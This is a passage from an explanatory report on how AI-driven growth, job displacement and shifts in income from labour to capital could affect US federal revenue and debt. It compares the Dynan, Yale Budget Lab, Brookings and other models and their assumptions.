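The 30 points depend on Congress accepting a smaller government relative to the economy for three decades. Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may therefore be "at least partly illusory". Discretionary spending, revenue, and benefits outside Social Security and the major health programmes have all shown no long-run trend relative to GDP. In *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner say more strongly that much of the improvement relies on spending patterns that don't match what policymakers have done in the past.

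If Congress kept revenue and non-interest spending at their baseline shares of GDP, only the 7 points from existing debt would remain. That is probably too pessimistic, because part of the saving happens automatically, as existing pensions rise with prices unless Congress changes the law. Congress would, however, have to choose every year to let discretionary spending grow more slowly than GDP.

Some people would welcome that outcome. They might think benefits should guarantee a minimum standard of living and needn't keep pace with average incomes, and many retirees would gain from rising share prices anyway. But past growth gives little reason to expect Congress to agree. Real median personal income in the United States is more than 50 percent higher than it was half a century ago, and there is still little public support for higher taxes or lower benefits.

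### Why inequality reduces debt

In the unequal-growth scenario, GDP follows the same path, but households in the top fifth receive all the additional income. Debt falls by another 10 points because these households pay a larger share of their income in tax. According to CBO figures for 2022, federal taxes took 25.9 percent of income in the top fifth and 20.6 percent across all households. The fall in debt is smaller than the income tax brackets alone would suggest, because more earnings are above the ceiling for Social Security tax.

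By 2056, the additional income is about 14 percent of GDP, so the calculation for that year is:

additional revenue = 14 percent of GDP × (0.259 − 0.206) = 0.7 percent of GDP

Over 30 years, that adds about 11 points to the debt. Part of the increase comes from health care for people on low incomes. Without a pay rise, fewer of them earn too much to qualify for Medicaid and children's health insurance, so Dynan and colleagues assume that the saving on those programmes is a third smaller than under shared growth.

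They use the average tax rate on everything these households earn, though an additional dollar of salary is usually taxed at a higher rate. If AI mainly raised top salaries, revenue would probably rise by more than they estimate. Some research suggests AI could instead help less educated workers most. Their estimates omit this case, but the same reasoning implies that it would reduce debt by less than 39 points.

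The budget looks better under unequal growth only if Congress does nothing about the inequality. Spending an additional 0.7 percent of GDP a year by 2056 on the other four-fifths of households would use up the gain.

### Why doubling the growth adds nothing

The gains-to-capital scenario has twice as much additional growth as the others, yet debt falls by the same 49 points as under unequal growth. This is because owners of capital receive all the additional income, and Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect only 15 percent of it in taxes.

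The paper gets to 15 percent in stages. For new investments that earn just enough to cover the cost of funding them, CBO estimates tax rates of about 6 percent on equipment and 21 percent on buildings and other structures. The paper uses 10 percent as a rough average of these rates.

Income from existing assets, and profits above that normal return, face higher taxes. Companies first pay corporate tax of 21 percent, and shareholders then pay tax on what is left. The top rate on long-term capital gains is 23.8 percent, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). But shareholders owe it only when they sell, and their heirs owe nothing on gains made before they inherited. Dynan and colleagues therefore assume an effective rate of 9 percent, about a third of the average tax rate for the top fifth. Together, the two taxes take:

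1 − (1 − 0.21) × (1 − 0.09) = 28 percent

They assume that AI's capital income is split evenly between the two kinds, which gives an average rate of 19 percent. They then lower the rate to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion, which is 42 percent below the 25.9 percent they used for unequal growth.

If workers in the top fifth shared in the gains, so that the 25.9 percent rate applied, debt would fall by 94 points instead of 49 and end up at about 81 percent of GDP, below its current level. The two results imply that each percentage point of tax on the additional income reduces debt by about 4 points. The figures marked "about" in this table use that ratio.

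| Assumption about the additional income | Tax rate (%) | Reduction in debt (points of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| All normal returns on new investment, no evasion | 10 | about 28 |
| Main estimate | 15 | 49 |
| Half of each kind, no evasion | 19 | about 65 |
| Labour and capital in the top fifth share it | 25.9 | 94 |
| All existing assets and above-normal profits, no evasion | 28 | about 103 |

So the exact match with unequal growth is a coincidence. The allowance for evasion is a guess, and it alone changes the debt by about 16 points. The 50-50 split matters even more. If AI companies competed away most of their above-normal profits, the rate would be near the top of the table. If a few kept their prices high, it would be closer to the bottom, and the government would collect more from capital income than from the present mix. For comparison, Britain's OBR assumed a rate of 27 percent on British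 profits.

A separate study supports the broader finding that a shift towards capital removes a large part of the fiscal gain. Yale's Budget Lab estimated that AI would add roughly twice as much revenue if the shares of capital and labour stayed at their 2026 levels, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The equivalent ratio in the gains-to-capital scenario is about 1.7. Debt falls most when twice the growth comes without a shift in income from labour to capital, so Tax Policy Center is wrong to write that it falls most with such a shift.

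In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a report for the research institute RAND, Price and Suresh (2026) estimate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. They also consider a case in which AI is so cheap and widely available that companies earn little profit from it. Prices would then fall, and so could revenue, because nobody pays income tax on the benefit of cheaper goods. Falling prices would also make existing debt harder to repay. None of the four scenarios described here covers this case, because in all of them the gains from AI reach someone as taxable income.

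### What if nobody replaces the lost work?

Job losses have no separate effect on debt in these scenarios. In the job-churn scenario, unemployment rises by 1 percentage point and labour force participation falls by 1 point over the next decade, but the remaining workers offset this with longer hours or better skills. In the gains-to-capital scenario, unemployment rises by 2 points and participation falls by 4 over 30 years, and additional investment makes up for the missing workers. In both scenarios, Dynan and colleagues keep GDP on the path that TFP growth implies.

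The job losses are also larger than the 2 and 6 percent in their table. They seem to have added the changes in the unemployment and participation rates, but the unemployment rate is a share of the labour force and the participation rate is a share of all adults. Only about 62 percent of adults are in the labour force, so a 4-point fall in participation removes about 6.5 percent of it. With the rise in unemployment included, employment falls by about 8 percent, or roughly 14 million people, in the gains-to-capital scenario, and by about 2.6 percent under job churn.

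If nothing replaced that work and GDP fell in proportion, the economy would be about 24 percent larger than in the baseline after 30 years of gains to capital, instead of 35 percent. Under job churn, debt might fall by 35 to 40 points instead of 49, before counting any additional benefit claims. Dynan and colleagues acknowledge that debt would fall by less in this case but don't estimate the difference.

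They also ignore the tax that displaced workers used to pay on their old wages, because many of these workers might be low-paid, with average income tax rates no higher than the rate on capital. In the RAND brief *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, Wenger (2026) instead expects AI to hit well-paid workers hardest, including lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals. He cites an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. If work worth 9 percent of GDP, about 15 percent of labour income, moved to capital over that period, and the tax rate on it fell from 25.9 to 15 percent, revenue would drop by about 1 percent of GDP a year. This would add more than 20 points to debt by 2056 and cancel almost half of the improvement.

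The effect on the budget also depends on how fast AI displaces workers. When demand for a skill declines over decades, many workers retire before they lose their jobs, and young people train for something else. Fourteen million jobs over 30 years averages fewer than half a million a year. Price and Suresh look at a faster transition in which AI displaces 10 percent of the workforce, and conclude that the shock to the budget would be like that of a recession even if everyone eventually found a similar job at similar pay.

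*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours technological innovation, argues that the concern is overstated. It says the tax base would erode only if the labour share fell sharply for many years, which it considers highly unlikely because displaced workers find other work. Past automation mostly supports this. But the labour share can also fall while everyone keeps a job, if pay grows more slowly than output, and this accounts for most of the fall in the gains-to-capital scenario. If labour starts with 58 percent of GDP and gets none of the 35 percent gain, its share drops to about 43 percent.

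### What Congress might do in response

All the debt figures assume that Congress changes nothing, which is harder to believe in the more disruptive scenarios. Dynan and colleagues discuss many possible responses without estimating the budget effects of most of them. Those effects would range from much smaller than the 49 points to far larger.

Help for people who lose their jobs is among the cheaper options. Unemployment insurance generally pays about half of a worker's previous wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. It works whatever caused the job loss, but six months may be too short for someone who has to change occupation. Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who take a lower-paid job. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for workers displaced by trade, paid those aged 50 or older half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Research found that this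 substantially raised employment and earnings in the short run. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022. Training has a mixed record, but courses built around industries that are hiring locally have had better results.

Permanent displacement would call for a larger response. The government could employ people directly. Dynan and colleagues think care for children and older people would suit such a programme better than public works, which now need more skilled labour and equipment than in the 1930s. The government could also free up jobs by lowering the ages for full Social Security benefits and Medicare, which would reverse decades of policy and add to the cost of both programmes. Or it could make workers cheaper to hire by abolishing payroll taxes. These bring in 5.7 percent of GDP a year, so the lost revenue would exceed the whole 49-point improvement within nine years.

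A universal basic income of $15,000 per person per year would cost over $5 trillion a year, or about 16 percent of today's GDP. Four years of payments would exceed the 30-year improvement in debt, unless the programme replaced existing benefits. Paying the same amount only to 14 million displaced workers would cost about $210 billion a year, or 0.7 percent of GDP.

Congress could pay for such programmes by raising existing taxes on capital, or by taxing wealth or consumption. Higher taxes on capital would discourage some investment and push some of it abroad. The government could also buy shares, through a sovereign wealth fund or accounts for individuals. When companies avoid tax, more is left for their shareholders, so public ownership would capture some of the profits that taxes miss. But a fund that borrowed to buy shares would put public money at risk. If official projections counted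 the expected return without adjusting for that risk, the budget would look healthier than it was.

Dynan and colleagues conclude that standard theory gives no clear answer on whether the government should borrow more or less in anticipation of AI growth. People who will be richer later have a reason to spend some of the gain now, but higher returns on investment are a reason to save.

They are more definite about preparing early. They favour measures that would be useful in several scenarios and that Congress could expand if necessary, such as a small, modernised version of Trade Adjustment Assistance and modest purchases of shares. Waiting for clearer evidence would let Congress target its response better, but much of the policy debate about Chinese import competition in the 2000s came after the damage was entrenched. If AI made capital owners much richer, they might also gain enough political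 power to block a later response. In an interview with Harvard Griffin GSAS, *How AI Might Impact the Economy*, Dynan argues that people who disagree about AI and the size of government can still agree to help workers adapt.

The case for worker support is stronger than the case for buying shares, because trade and ordinary technological change will continue to displace people even if AI doesn't. Dynan and colleagues say the costs of both policies "might not be large", but do not estimate them.

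They also suggest automatic triggers, such as one that would start wage insurance if unemployment stayed above a set level. But this trigger might never operate in their gains-to-capital scenario, where the unemployment rate rises by only 2 points over 30 years. About 11 million of the 14 million people without work have left the labour force, so they don't count as unemployed. A trigger based on the share of adults in work would include both them and the unemployed, though it would need an adjustment for ageing.

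## Ten-year budget models: the Yale and Brookings studies

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, took its AI effects from a survey of economists and AI specialists, whereas Dynan and colleagues chose the effects in their 30-year scenarios themselves. A team at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, added costs that budget models usually leave out, such as those of longer lives and an arms race. The Yale and Brookings studies both look only about ten years ahead and find that AI would reduce deficits. In a third model, from May 2026, faster growth increases the deficit.

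### The survey behind the Yale study

Between October 2025 and February 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took about eight hours, and only 3 percent of the experts contacted completed it, so those who did may be unusually interested in AI.

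Respondents read three descriptions of what AI could do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take that person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. They forecast growth and employment both overall and assuming each scenario came true.

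| Economists' median forecast | Overall | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2025–29 (% a year) | 2.5 | 3.3 (1.2 to 5.5) |
| GDP growth, 2045–49 (% a year) | 2.5 | 3.5 (1.0 to 7.0) |
| Labour force participation, 2030 (%) | 61.0 | 59.1 |
| Labour force participation, 2050 (%) | 58.3 | 55.0 (45.5 to 61) |

The bracketed ranges for participation come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. All the bracketed ranges run from the median respondent's 10th percentile to the median respondent's 90th, so they show how unsure a typical economist is but not how much economists disagree. When Karger and colleagues pooled all the economists' distributions, the 90th percentile for growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress rose from 7.0 to 8.4 percent. The AI specialists expected more growth than the economists, with a median of 5.3 percent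 and a range of 2.3 to 9.3 percent.

The overall forecasts look cautious compared with the expected progress in AI, but they differ substantially from CBO's projections. CBO expects about 62 percent of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, nearly 4 percentage points more than the economists do. The economists mostly explained their modest growth forecasts by pointing out that firms took decades to make full use of electricity and computers.

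Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. Better information about AI capabilities would therefore not resolve most of the disagreement about growth.

### Yale's results for 2035

Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports the main results of Yale's study. The Yale team assumed productivity would grow by 2.5 percent a year, up from 1.8 percent over the past decade, and put this into a small model of the economy and the budget. They ran the model with full employment, and then with a fall in labour force participation and two levels of support for displaced workers.

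| Yale scenario | Federal debt in 2035 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| No AI productivity surge | 118 |
| Faster productivity, full employment | 100.3 |
| Faster productivity, lower participation, $5,500 a year per displaced worker | about 108 |
| Faster productivity, lower participation, about $42,000 a year per displaced worker | 112 |

The lower payment is about what the government now spends per unemployed worker, and the higher one about what it spends per retiree. With full employment, the deficit in 2035 is 3.7 percent of GDP instead of 6.2 percent, and debt stays close to its current level.

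According to Angelo (2026), in *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis*, the 2.5 percent figure is the economists' median forecast for labour productivity growth from 2025 to 2030. Their median forecast for GDP growth is also 2.5 percent. The two forecasts are consistent only if total hours worked hardly change, which is plausible if population growth offsets falling participation. The full-employment scenario is therefore more optimistic than the survey it draws on.

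If productivity growth would otherwise have been 1.8 percent, and the faster rate lasted until 2035, GDP would be about 6 percent larger. That alone would lower debt from 118 to about 111 percent of GDP. The other 11 points must come from smaller deficits. Angelo reports that stabilising the debt requires the government to hold spending steady. As in the 30-year scenarios, much of the improvement would disappear if Congress let spending grow with the economy.

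Angelo also writes that AI could fully stop the rise in debt only if the government gave up supporting displaced workers. Judging by Yale's figures, refusing support would probably not be enough. Raising the payment from $5,500 to about $42,000 adds about 4 points to debt, so the first $5,500 should add only about 0.6 points. Yet debt is nearly 8 points higher in the scenario with basic support than with full employment. About 7 of those points must come from fewer people working, and they would remain even if the government paid displaced workers nothing.

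Gaudette and Moller (2026) report smaller effects on the deficit in *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way. They write that Yale's productivity scenario lowers the 2035 deficit by 1.63 percent of GDP, or by 0.78 percent with job losses and some support. The Axios figures imply a reduction of 2.5 percent with full employment. The smaller numbers may be for the primary deficit, which excludes interest, since reducing debt by 18 points would save about another 0.7 percent of GDP in interest.

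Yale's May results don't settle how much the tax system would collect if income moved from wages to profits. A follow-up in July combined a falling labour share with GDP growth of 3.3 percent a year, the economists' median forecast under rapid AI progress. Axios reports that federal revenue would then be $216 billion higher in 2030, about a tenth of that year's projected deficit. In Yale's slow-growth scenario, revenue barely changes.

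### The Brookings model

Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, start with a conventional productivity boom and then add effects specific to AI. They simulate four scenarios:

- a traditional boom that raises productivity across the economy
- one that disrupts the labour market
- one concentrated in health
- a composite of all three

In the traditional boom, higher GDP raises revenue and higher interest rates raise the cost of debt. AI could also make health care less wasteful. The annual deficit falls from about 6 percent of GDP now to 2 percent in 2036. Harris and colleagues describe the reduction as about 5 percentage points, presumably because the deficit would otherwise have risen, as it does in CBO's baseline, to 6.7 percent in 2036.

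Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, puts the saving at $2.2 trillion. That is 4.8 percent of CBO's projected GDP for 2036, so it must be the saving for that year alone, not a ten-year total.

A saving that large would require much faster growth. *Elon Musk says AI is the only way* (Pringle 2026) quotes the Brookings team's view that revenue grows roughly in proportion to GDP in the long run. If the whole saving came from such revenue and from lower interest payments on a smaller debt, with other spending unchanged in dollars, GDP in 2036 would have to be about 22 percent above CBO's baseline. That would take about 2 percentage points of additional growth every year. Cheaper health care would reduce the growth needed, but this still looks like a much bigger shock than Yale's, and possibly bigger than the economists' median under rapid AI progress.

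### How $2.2 trillion shrinks by more than half

Harris and colleagues then consider five ways AI could add to the deficit: more people live to retirement age, fewer people work, income moves from wages to more lightly taxed profits, interest rates rise, and competition with other countries pushes up defence spending. Pringle reports that these effects remove between half and two-thirds of the saving, or $1.1 to $1.5 trillion. That leaves a deficit of about 4 to 5 percent of GDP.

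The middle column of this table shows the Brookings estimates as Bove gives them. The last column is a rough conversion of each estimate into its effect on the 2036 deficit.

| Source of additional cost | Brookings estimate | Effect on the 2036 deficit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lives | 3 million more people of retirement age | about 180 |
| Higher interest rates | About $60 billion by 2036 | 60 |
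| Defence | Over $350 billion in ten years | 35–65 |
| Fewer workers, and income moving to profits | 6 million fewer people working | 800–1,200 |
| Total | Half to two-thirds of the saving | 1,100–1,500 |

The figure for longer lives is based on government spending per retiree growing by 3.5 percent a year from its current $42,400. The defence range depends on whether the additional spending is the same every year or builds up steadily. The figure for workers and profits is the total minus the other three.

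On these numbers, the labour market and the tax system account for roughly three-quarters of the lost saving. Six million people make up about 3.5 percent of the labour force. If nobody replaced their output, revenue would fall by almost $300 billion in 2036, and supporting them would cost between $50 billion and $360 billion at Yale's two payment levels, adjusted for growth. Most of the rest would come from income shifting to profits.

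Defence is the smallest of the five. An additional $350 billion over ten years is about 0.1 percent of GDP, while CBO's baseline already assumes that discretionary spending, which includes defence, will fall by 1.1 percent of GDP. A serious arms race could cost far more than the Brookings study allows. One that raised annual defence spending by 1 percent of GDP would cost about $460 billion in 2036 alone.

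### Why longer lives cost money

The mortality channel is unusual because it increases government costs when AI succeeds in helping people live longer. A retiree who lives another year collects another year of Social Security and Medicare benefits but typically pays much less tax than a worker.

Two of the Brookings researchers had previously worked on *The Fiscal Frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2025), which modelled how AI could change federal spending on Social Security, Medicare and interest over 20 years. The paper varied death rates, the price of health care and the amount of care people use. Depending on the combination, the annual deficit in 2044 was from 0.82 percent of GDP lower to 1.63 percent higher. Better medicine can raise costs both by keeping more people alive and by leading each of them to use more care.

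The effect on the budget therefore depends on which harms AI prevents. Harris and colleagues cite an estimate that diagnostic errors cause 371,000 deaths and 424,000 permanent disabilities in the United States each year. Medical spending on people with disabilities is about 2.5 times as high as on other people, so preventing a disability tends to save money, whereas keeping a retiree alive tends to add to spending.

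By the same estimate, if AI prevented every one of those deaths for ten years, at most 3.7 million more people would be alive at the end. The number would be lower once some of them had died of other causes, and some of the survivors would be below retirement age. Using the Brookings figure of 3 million additional people of retirement age therefore amounts to assuming dramatic medical progress within a decade, and Bove describes the figure as part of a highly disruptive scenario.

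Past gains in longevity have raised pension spending more than health spending. Einav and Finkelstein (2026), in *Elderly Health and Longevity in The US*, used Medicare survey data from 1992 to 2019 to estimate how changes in older people's health and life expectancy affected Social Security and Medicare. Expected lifetime spending per person rose by 14 percent for Social Security and 6 percent for Medicare, partly because the 2.4 years of life that people gained were healthy ones. If AI extends life in the same way, Social Security would bear most of the cost.

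Healthier people might also retire later and pay more tax. The Social Security Trustees already assume that people who live longer will work longer, but the 2025 Brookings paper leaves out payroll taxes and so misses this benefit. The size of the benefit would depend on whether employers still wanted older workers, which is doubtful in a scenario where AI has pushed 6 million people out of work.

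### A model in which faster growth worsens the deficit

The Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026) presents results from a model that treats health care as a separate sector with very slow productivity growth. The model closely resembles the one in Warshawsky, Mantus and Pang's *A Unified Long-Run Macroeconomic Projection of Health Care Spending, the Federal Budget*, an AEI working paper. Official agencies often set important variables by extending past trends, whereas Warshawsky and colleagues let supply and demand determine them together.

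| Result in 2035 | Productivity growth of 1.8% | Productivity growth of 2.7% |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | $102,000 | $110,000 |
| Rise in health prices relative to other prices (% a year) | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Health spending (% of GDP) | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| Real interest rate on federal debt (%) | 2.53 | 3.04 |
| Federal deficit (% of GDP) | 7.2 | 7.9 |

AI raises productivity in most of the economy but not in hospitals, so it adds to the cost pressure that Britain's OBR describes in the health service. People also want more health care as they get richer. Interest rates rise because firms need scarce capital for data centres and other equipment.

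The separate health sector explains only part of the larger deficit. The government pays for about half of US health spending, according to the Washington Examiner, so a rise in that spending of 0.7 percent of GDP costs the government about 0.35 percent of GDP. If debt is around 115 percent of GDP and the government has refinanced most of it by 2035, an interest rate half a point higher costs up to 0.6 percent of GDP. Without the additional health spending, the deficit would still be about 7.5 percent of GDP, larger than with slow growth.

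These two costs add up to more than the 0.7-point increase in the deficit, so the rest of the budget must improve by about a quarter of a point. That is a small gain for an economy that is 8 percent larger, and it suggests that most other spending keeps pace with GDP.

Faster growth can still lower the debt ratio when deficits are larger. Growth that is 0.9 points faster reduces a debt ratio of about 110 percent of GDP by an additional point each year, or roughly 9 points by 2035. If the extra deficits rise gradually to 0.7 percent of GDP, they add back only about 3 points. Debt would therefore end up about 6 points lower with faster growth, even though the article concludes that AI makes the fiscal situation worse. That advantage could disappear later because, according to the Washington Examiner, the effects on the deficit keep growing after the first ten years.

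### Which assumptions drive the results

| | Yale | Brookings | Separate health sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth assumption | Productivity growth of 2.5% | A once-in-a-generation productivity boom | Productivity growth of 2.7% |
| Interest rates | Higher rates would offset part of the gain | Add about $60 billion by 2036 | Half a point higher by 2035 |
| Employment | Full employment, or lower participation | Up to 6 million fewer people working | Follows demographics |
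| Policy response | None, or one of two levels of support | More people use existing programmes, and defence spending rises | None |
| Deficit without AI boom (% of GDP) | 6.2 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| Deficit with AI boom (% of GDP) | 3.7 with full employment | 2, or about 4–5 with the added costs | 7.9 |

Harris and colleagues find that the growth rate affects projected deficits far more than any other variable in their model. A much more cautious estimate by Gaudette and Moller is consistent with this finding. They applied CBO's budget rules to the productivity gains that the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects from AI. They estimate that AI raises GDP by about 1.9 percent by 2035 and reduces federal debt by only $435 billion, or about 1 percent of GDP, compared with 18 percent in Yale's full-employment scenario.

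Spending is probably the main reason the health sector model gives the opposite result from Yale's. Faster growth can't be the reason, because productivity grows slightly faster in the health sector model. In Yale's full-employment scenario, spending stays steady while GDP grows. In the health sector model, health costs grow faster than GDP, and most other spending seems to keep up with it. Having other spending keep up with GDP seems closer to how Congress has behaved.

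The budget effect also depends heavily on interest rates. Even with a decade of savings from the Brookings boom, federal debt would be around $45 trillion in 2036. An additional interest cost of $60 billion on that debt implies an average rate only about 0.13 percentage points higher, unless the figure already subtracts interest saved on a smaller debt. The half-point rise in the health sector model would cost about $225 billion. In CBO's scenarios, interest rates rise about as much as TFP growth does, which could cost several hundred billion dollars a year after a boom as large as the one Brookings seems to assume.

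Employment has a large effect on the budget in both the Yale and Brookings studies, mostly because people leave the labour force rather than become unemployed. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect an unemployment rate of only 6 percent even under rapid AI progress. Unemployment insurance would therefore do little for many people who lose work, and the budget cost would depend on whether they qualified for disability benefits, food aid or a new programme.

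A ten-year horizon also leaves out much of the effect on employment. The economists forecast that labour force participation would be 2.4 percentage points lower under rapid AI progress than under slow progress in 2030, and 4.2 points lower in 2050. The cost of longer lives would also grow each decade as more people survived into their eighties and nineties. Both studies leave out the survey's most extreme answers. Under rapid progress, the median economist sees a 10 percent chance that growth will exceed 7 percent a year in the late 2040s, and a 10 percent chance that fewer than 45.5 percent of adults will be in the labour force by 2050.

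## When growth or job loss goes far beyond the official range

Most of the budget scenarios described so far add one or two percentage points to annual growth. Some economic models in which AI can do most human work produce growth of 10 percent a year or more, which would double the economy about every seven years. At that speed, debt depends mainly on the interest rate and on what governments can still tax.

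### How growth could reach 10 percent

In the production functions that official agencies use, capital has diminishing returns. A second computer helps a worker less than the first one did, so the number of workers limits how much firms gain from buying more equipment. AI that could replace workers would remove this limit. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider the extreme case, in which labour drops out of production altogether:

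output = A × capital

growth = share of output reinvested × A − depreciation

Here A is what a dollar of capital produces in a year. Suppose the economy reinvests 25 percent of its output and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year. If $3 of capital produces $1 a year, the economy grows only 3.3 percent a year. If the same capital produces $1.80, growth reaches 10 percent. For growth to be that fast, machines must therefore both replace workers and be cheap relative to what they produce.

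Automated research could make them cheaper. In this formula, a higher A raises the growth rate as well as the level of output. The larger economy can then pay for more AI researchers, who raise A again. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018) that this loop could make growth accelerate without limit under some conditions, but that hard-to-automate tasks could prevent this.

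Many growth models produce growth of 20 percent a year or more once AI can do every task, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulate a scenario in which AI takes over all tasks within 20 years. Growth rises to about 18 percent a year, and wages eventually collapse. Wages can keep rising if enough tasks always remain too complex for machines. Fast growth could therefore leave a government with either rapidly growing wage tax revenue or almost none.

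The research organisation Epoch AI built a more detailed model, *GATE* (2025). It converts spending on chips and research into computing power, computing power into the share of tasks AI can do, and automation into output. Part of that output pays for more chips. Epoch AI reports that world output in the model grows by 12 percent a year when AI does 40 percent of tasks, even when the model includes investor uncertainty and obstacles to workers changing jobs.

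Epoch AI's *GATE* model leaves out AI's effect on other kinds of research, which makes its growth figures too low. But it also assumes that software can replace people in every task, when many tasks would need robots. A finance ministry couldn't put the results directly into a budget model, because *GATE* has no wages, prices or interest rates.

Small changes in what AI can do produce very different economies in these models. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, use one framework to model three scenarios up to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. A RAND simulation for 2025 to 2045 falls in between. In it, AI agents that act on their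 own add 3.8 percentage points to annual growth compared with AI that people use only as a tool, provided developers solve the safety problems.

### Why growth might stay much lower

Tasks that AI can't speed up could hold back the rest of the economy. Suppose production needs many tasks and firms can't easily substitute one for another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). If AI did half of the tasks instantly and for free, output would only double, because the other half would take as long as before. If all the displaced workers moved into the remaining tasks, output would quadruple instead. That equals about 12 years of 12 percent growth, after which growth would stop unless AI took over more tasks.

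Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it is also why the OBR expects health care to become more expensive. This is a good reason to doubt that AI confined to office work would produce decades of explosive growth. The objection is weaker if robots eventually do the other tasks too. With 90 percent of tasks automated, output in the same example would rise tenfold even if no worker moved.

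Physical limits would still constrain growth. Data centres need electricity and cooling, robots need minerals and factories, and a five-year clinical trial would take five years even if AI designed it. Adoption also takes time, and laws could reserve some work for people, such as judging court cases. Dynan and colleagues cite research by Jones showing that output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years, despite several major new technologies. AI might likewise replace older sources of growth instead of adding to them.

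Measured GDP could also miss much of what AI produces. If legal advice became almost free, people would spend less on it and it would count for less in GDP. The debt ratio compares debt with GDP in cash terms, which falling prices would hold down. If real output grew by 10 percent a year while prices fell by 4 percent, cash GDP would grow by about 5.6 percent. Central banks would probably try to prevent deflation on that scale, but they might not fully succeed.

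### How soon

Some forecasters now think AI with these abilities could arrive within two years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November by the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that by some point in 2027 an AI company would prefer automated researchers to the world's best human ones. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

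Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has therefore made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In even their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance. Either progress has changed sharply or METR's estimate is too high. METR itself would not be surprised if overall progress were as little as 1.3 times or as much as 3 times as fast as before.

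Others also now expect earlier dates than they did before. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that many people are sceptical. The economists in the survey behind Yale's study gave their rapid scenario for 2030 only a 14 percent chance.

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues at the OECD expect much smaller effects. In *AI meets trade*, they estimate that AI will add 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per person over the next decade, depending on the country. The AI Futures Project forecasts capabilities rather than income, so the two forecasts could both be right for a few years if firms adopted AI slowly, but they would be hard to reconcile over a decade. If the AI Futures Project is right, a ten-year budget projection made in 2027 would cover nearly the entire transition.

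### Ten years of debt at extreme rates

The ordinary debt equation still holds at these growth rates. The table starts with debt at 100 percent of GDP and applies the equation ten times. All rates are in cash terms, so 12 percent growth means about 10 percent after 2 percent inflation.

| Growth (%) | Interest rate (%) | Primary deficit (% of GDP) | Debt after ten years (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
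| 4 | 4 | 2 | 120 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 73 |
| 12 | 12 | 2 | 120 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 105 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 160 |

Tripling growth reduces debt by 47 percentage points of GDP if the interest rate rises only to 6 percent, but doesn't reduce it at all if the rate rises to 12 percent. In the last two rows, revenue is lower by 4 percent of GDP, close to the 3.8 percent that the OBR estimated for a halving of the wage share. With fast growth, this loss cancels about two-thirds of the improvement in debt. Without fast growth, as might happen if AI replaced workers but hardly raised output, debt reaches 160 percent of GDP.

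ITIF, which doubts that AI will erode the tax base, calculates that labour's share of US income would have to fall from 57 to about 52 percent in a single year for tax revenue to fall at all, and that growth would reverse the fall by the second year. This calculation measures revenue in dollars rather than as a share of GDP, and the case is even stronger at 12 percent growth. A government whose revenue fell from 30 to 26 percent of GDP over ten years would still collect 2.7 times as many dollars. The lower share matters only if spending keeps pace with GDP, as assumed in the table. Spending mostly has kept pace in the past, but governments have never had to decide how much to spend when the economy triples in cash terms within a decade.

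### What sets the interest rate

The 73 percent result holds only if growth stays six percentage points above the interest rate, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would.

Investment demand would push interest rates up. In the economy without labour, capital earns A minus depreciation, and growth is lower because people consume part of what capital produces. In the earlier example with 10 percent growth, the return on capital would be 55 percent a year. At that return, people would surely reinvest more than a quarter of output, which would narrow the gap between growth and the return on capital but not close it. Governments pay less than the return on capital because their bonds are safer. The interest rate on government debt could therefore stay below growth, but only if investors accepted a very low return for that safety.

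Saving decisions mostly point the same way. In the standard theory:

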